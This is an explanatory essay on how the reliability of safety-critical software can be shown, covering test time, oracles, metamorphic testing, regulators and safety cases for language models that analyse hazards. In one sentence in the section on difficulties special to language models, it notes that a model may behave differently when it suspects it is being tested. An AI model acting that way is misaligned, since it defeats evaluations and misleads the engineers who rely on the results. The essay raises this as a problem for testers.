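In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test aircraft systems against such targets. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would fail about once every ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

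Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. The paper cites data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

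Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. A language model that analyses hazards is closer to the exception, since an engineer might ask it one question a day. Testing it to the same target would then take about 400 million questions, which 10,000 copies of the model could answer in two weeks at 30 seconds each.

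But someone has to decide whether each answer is right. At ten minutes each, checking even 30,000 answers would take an engineer 5,000 hours, or about three years of work. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift in ordinary software, where simulation has made very long tests feasible and more of the doubt now concerns the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. If the engineer overlooks half of the wrong answers, 30,000 trials with no detected failures support a claim of only one failure in 5,000.

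Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper also asks what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another t hours without failure, after t₀ clean hours, is

P = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of a billion more, an observer must already have seen a billion, or have had strong grounds for confidence before the test began.

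Those grounds are hard to find. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, the same reasoning gives the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success, so even after ten successes the next project has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining different kinds of evidence justifies more confidence, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

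How much reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011, when they objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. They wrote that a nuclear protection system may in principle need only a few lines of code and no operating system. A language model is at the opposite extreme of complexity.

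### How certified industries respond

Aviation regulators rely on development assurance, the documented process described earlier, rather than asking developers to measure a failure rate for software. Daniels and Tudor note that the aviation software standard, DO-178C, warns that meeting one of its levels does not imply any such rate. IEC 61508 takes a similar approach but also highly recommends statistical testing for validating systems at the strictest level.

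Engineers disagree about which approach is right. Littlewood and Strigini described the aviation standard of the time as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, certifying by another method that was insufficient. Daniels and Tudor think the statistics are the weaker part, because the statistics rely on the assumption that a program has the same chance of success on every run. If a program that mishandles leap days had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for about 35,000 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini had already answered in 2011 that engineers can't choose between assurance methods without estimating how well each one works, which also requires probabilities.

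Both objections apply to language models. A wording that no tester tried is like the leap day, so a clean record may be no evidence of how the model will handle it. But development assurance can't easily replace the record. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that certification requires developers to trace each software function to a documented requirement, and a trained model has no lines of code that correspond to its requirements.

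When a system has few enough possible inputs, engineers can test all of them instead of a sample. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for two simplified systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The correct advice is in a table too large for an aircraft's computers, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in compressed form. They then checked each network against every entry in the table and used a small lookup table to store the correct advice for the entries it got wrong. The best designs got at least 97% of the entries right, and the lookup table corrected the rest.

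The guarantee covers the points in the table but not the values between them. It also requires a limited set of numerical inputs and a table that defines the right answer. Hazard descriptions in ordinary language have neither, so evaluators have to go back to sampling to test a language model's consistency.

### Difficulties special to language models

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a failure rate measured in tests predicts the rate in use only if the test cases are representative of real use. There is no agreed distribution of the ways engineers describe hazards, so testers have no basis for drawing a representative sample. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 neutrally worded questions, but once in 100 when the engineer mentions the verdict they expect. If 5% of real questions mention an expected verdict, the overall failure rate is about one in 2,000. A test of 30,000 neutral questions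 would have a 74% chance of finding no failures, and that result would support a claimed failure rate of about one in 10,000, a fifth of the true rate.

An organisation could record real questions and test each kind of framing separately. With 20 kinds, testing each against a target of one in 10,000 would take 600,000 trials in total. Engineers may also change how they ask as they get used to the model. Rewriting every case into one fixed form reduces the number of framings that reach the model, but the step that fills in the form then needs its own tests.

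Another difficulty is that trials on variants of one case are not independent. A developer might reach 30,000 by writing 1,000 cases in 30 wordings each. If a case is easy, the model will probably get all 30 right, so the later ones add little. Survey statisticians use an approximate correction:

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of variants per case and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ρ at 0.5, the 30,000 trials are worth about 1,900, which support a claim of only one failure in 650. A clean test also contains no failures from which to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count cases, and 1,000 cases support about one in 330.

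Daniels and Tudor point out that a statistical claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and with the same pattern of use. There is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, so a long clean record before the fix is weak evidence about the program after it. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, lists model updates among the changes that AI systems may be sensitive to. For a language model, the version includes the prompt's instructions, the documents the model consults and the software that runs it. An organisation that rents a model therefore needs its supplier to keep the version fixed, or the evidence may apply to a model no longer in service.

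A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt leads it to suspect a test, which makes the test itself a framing.

### Contradictions that need no answer key

Metamorphic testing, described earlier, avoids much of the work of judging answers, because the tester only needs to know how the right answers to two questions must be related.

Suppose a model reads an inspection report and estimates how many years a pipe has left before corrosion thins its wall below the minimum thickness. The model answers five years. A tester who doesn't know the corrosion rate then changes only the wall thickness, adding 1 mm, and the model answers four years. At the same corrosion rate, a thicker wall must last longer, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

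Suppose the wall is 1.5 mm above the minimum and loses 0.3 mm a year. The correct answers are 5 years for the original pipe and 8.3 for the thicker one. A model that misread the rate as 0.15 mm a year would answer 10 and 16.7. These answers pass the check because the thicker pipe lasts longer. They also pass a stricter check, that the lifetimes should be in the ratio 2.5 to 1.5, but both are twice the correct values. An engineer who relied on them would leave the pipe in service for years after it became unsafe.

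Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, point out that inconsistent answers prove an error, but answers can be consistent and still be wrong. If the two answers contradict each other in 2% of separate pairs, at least 1% of all the answers are wrong, because each contradictory pair contains at least one error. Finding no contradictions in 30,000 separate pairs limits the contradiction rate to about one in 10,000, but the share of wrong answers could still be anything from zero to 100%.

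The comparison also has to measure what matters. Patwardhan and colleagues repeatedly asked several earlier models 40 cybersecurity questions and used four measures to score the similarity of the replies. GPT-4o mini's replies to the factual questions scored about 90 out of 100 on a measure that ignores the order of the text and 30 on one that considers it. No model passed at their strictest setting, but two replies can differ in wording and still give the same advice.

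Testers can be wrong about how a change to a case should affect the verdict. At some plants, a second relief valve can make a tank more dangerous by adding another place for gas to leak, so a rule that assumes it can't would be wrong. Engineers who know the field therefore have to approve each rule. A program can then apply the rule to any number of cases, so rejecting a model this way takes little work. The checks also reduce the work of accepting a model, because if it gives the same verdict under ten framings of a case, an expert has to judge that verdict only once.

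### Where regulators stand

Aviation has the most detailed proposals. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The proposed rules apply to systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leave generative AI, which includes language models, to a later extension. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

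In June 2026, EASA went further than its proposed rules in a non-binding draft concept paper, which extends its guidance to systems operating with little or no human intervention. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary, reports that the draft includes language models and would accept off-the-shelf ones only under strict limits on how critical the task is. According to the same summary, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a system that learns, so it aims to bound and manage the uncertainty by declaring the conditions a system can handle and guarding against the rest.

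For a model that drafts hazard analyses, the most relevant passage is in a paper EASA wrote for a September 2026 conference. According to EASA, an AI tool may not need qualification (the formal demonstration that an organisation can rely on it) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the outputs without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An engineer who skims a model's report and signs it would therefore not exempt the model from qualification.

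Technical standards are still being developed. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, has worked since 2019 on guidelines for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. SAE International (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE listed the end of December 2026. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have fitted machine learning into existing assurance processes only up to level C, which covers failures classed as no worse than "major", and only for selected uses such as recognising runway signs. These narrow tasks have a defined set of inputs, so they are a poor precedent for a model that reads free text.

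Outside aviation, the European Union has delayed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk AI used as a safety component in regulated products until August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The Act applies directly to medical devices, but cars, trains and civil aircraft will mostly get equivalent requirements through their own legislation. Systems already in service by then will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. In industrial control, the draft third edition of IEC 61508 would allow some classes of AI software, as described earlier.

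Reliability requirements in nuclear power have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B some 20 years earlier. They saw no matching progress in engineers' ability to show that a system meets such a limit.

### What a safety case would contain

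A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For a language model that analyses hazards, it would have to support at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model is used only for the analyses it was assessed for | Written limits on the task, the plants and the users, and a log of real questions |
| Experts agree which facts should affect a verdict | A list of relevant changes and equivalent framings, fixed before testing |
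| The same input gives the same output | Deterministic computation and a fixed version of the model, prompt and documents |
| Rewording doesn't change the verdict | Clean trials for each kind of framing, counted by case, plus metamorphic tests |
| A relevant change does change it | Pairs of cases that differ in one decisive fact |
| The verdicts are right | Experts' judgements, made without seeing the model's answer first |
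| Other safeguards catch the remaining errors | Tests of the reviewer or verifier on the model's own mistakes |
| The evidence still applies | Monitoring in service, and rules for which changes require new tests |

Dangerous errors need to be counted separately. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Likewise, in a hazard analysis, a missed explosion risk and an unnecessary warning shouldn't cancel each other out.

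Designers can make this argument easier or harder. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler advise keeping the number of interacting parts low and their failures simple enough to model. For a language model, that favours having a separate checker examine the verdict. If the model is wrong at most once in 100 cases and the checker misses at most one in 100 of those errors, the system fails at most once in 10,000. Showing that the model meets its 1-in-100 limit takes only 300 trials without an error.

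The second figure, the checker's miss rate, takes more work to establish. To show that the checker misses at most one error in 100, testers must run it on 300 of the model's own wrong answers, and it must catch them all. If the model gets one question in 100 wrong, collecting that many wrong answers takes 30,000 questions, as many as testing the whole system would. Planted errors are quicker to produce but may be easier to catch than real ones.

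Engineers can avoid most of this work by using a checker simple enough to verify by other means. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how the right architecture reduces the calculation to simple arithmetic. If a short checking program has at most a one-in-100 chance of containing any fault that matters, engineers can multiply that chance by the model's failure rate without assuming that the program and the model fail independently. They would still need good evidence for the one-in-100 figure, and the model's verdict would have to be one that such a program can check.
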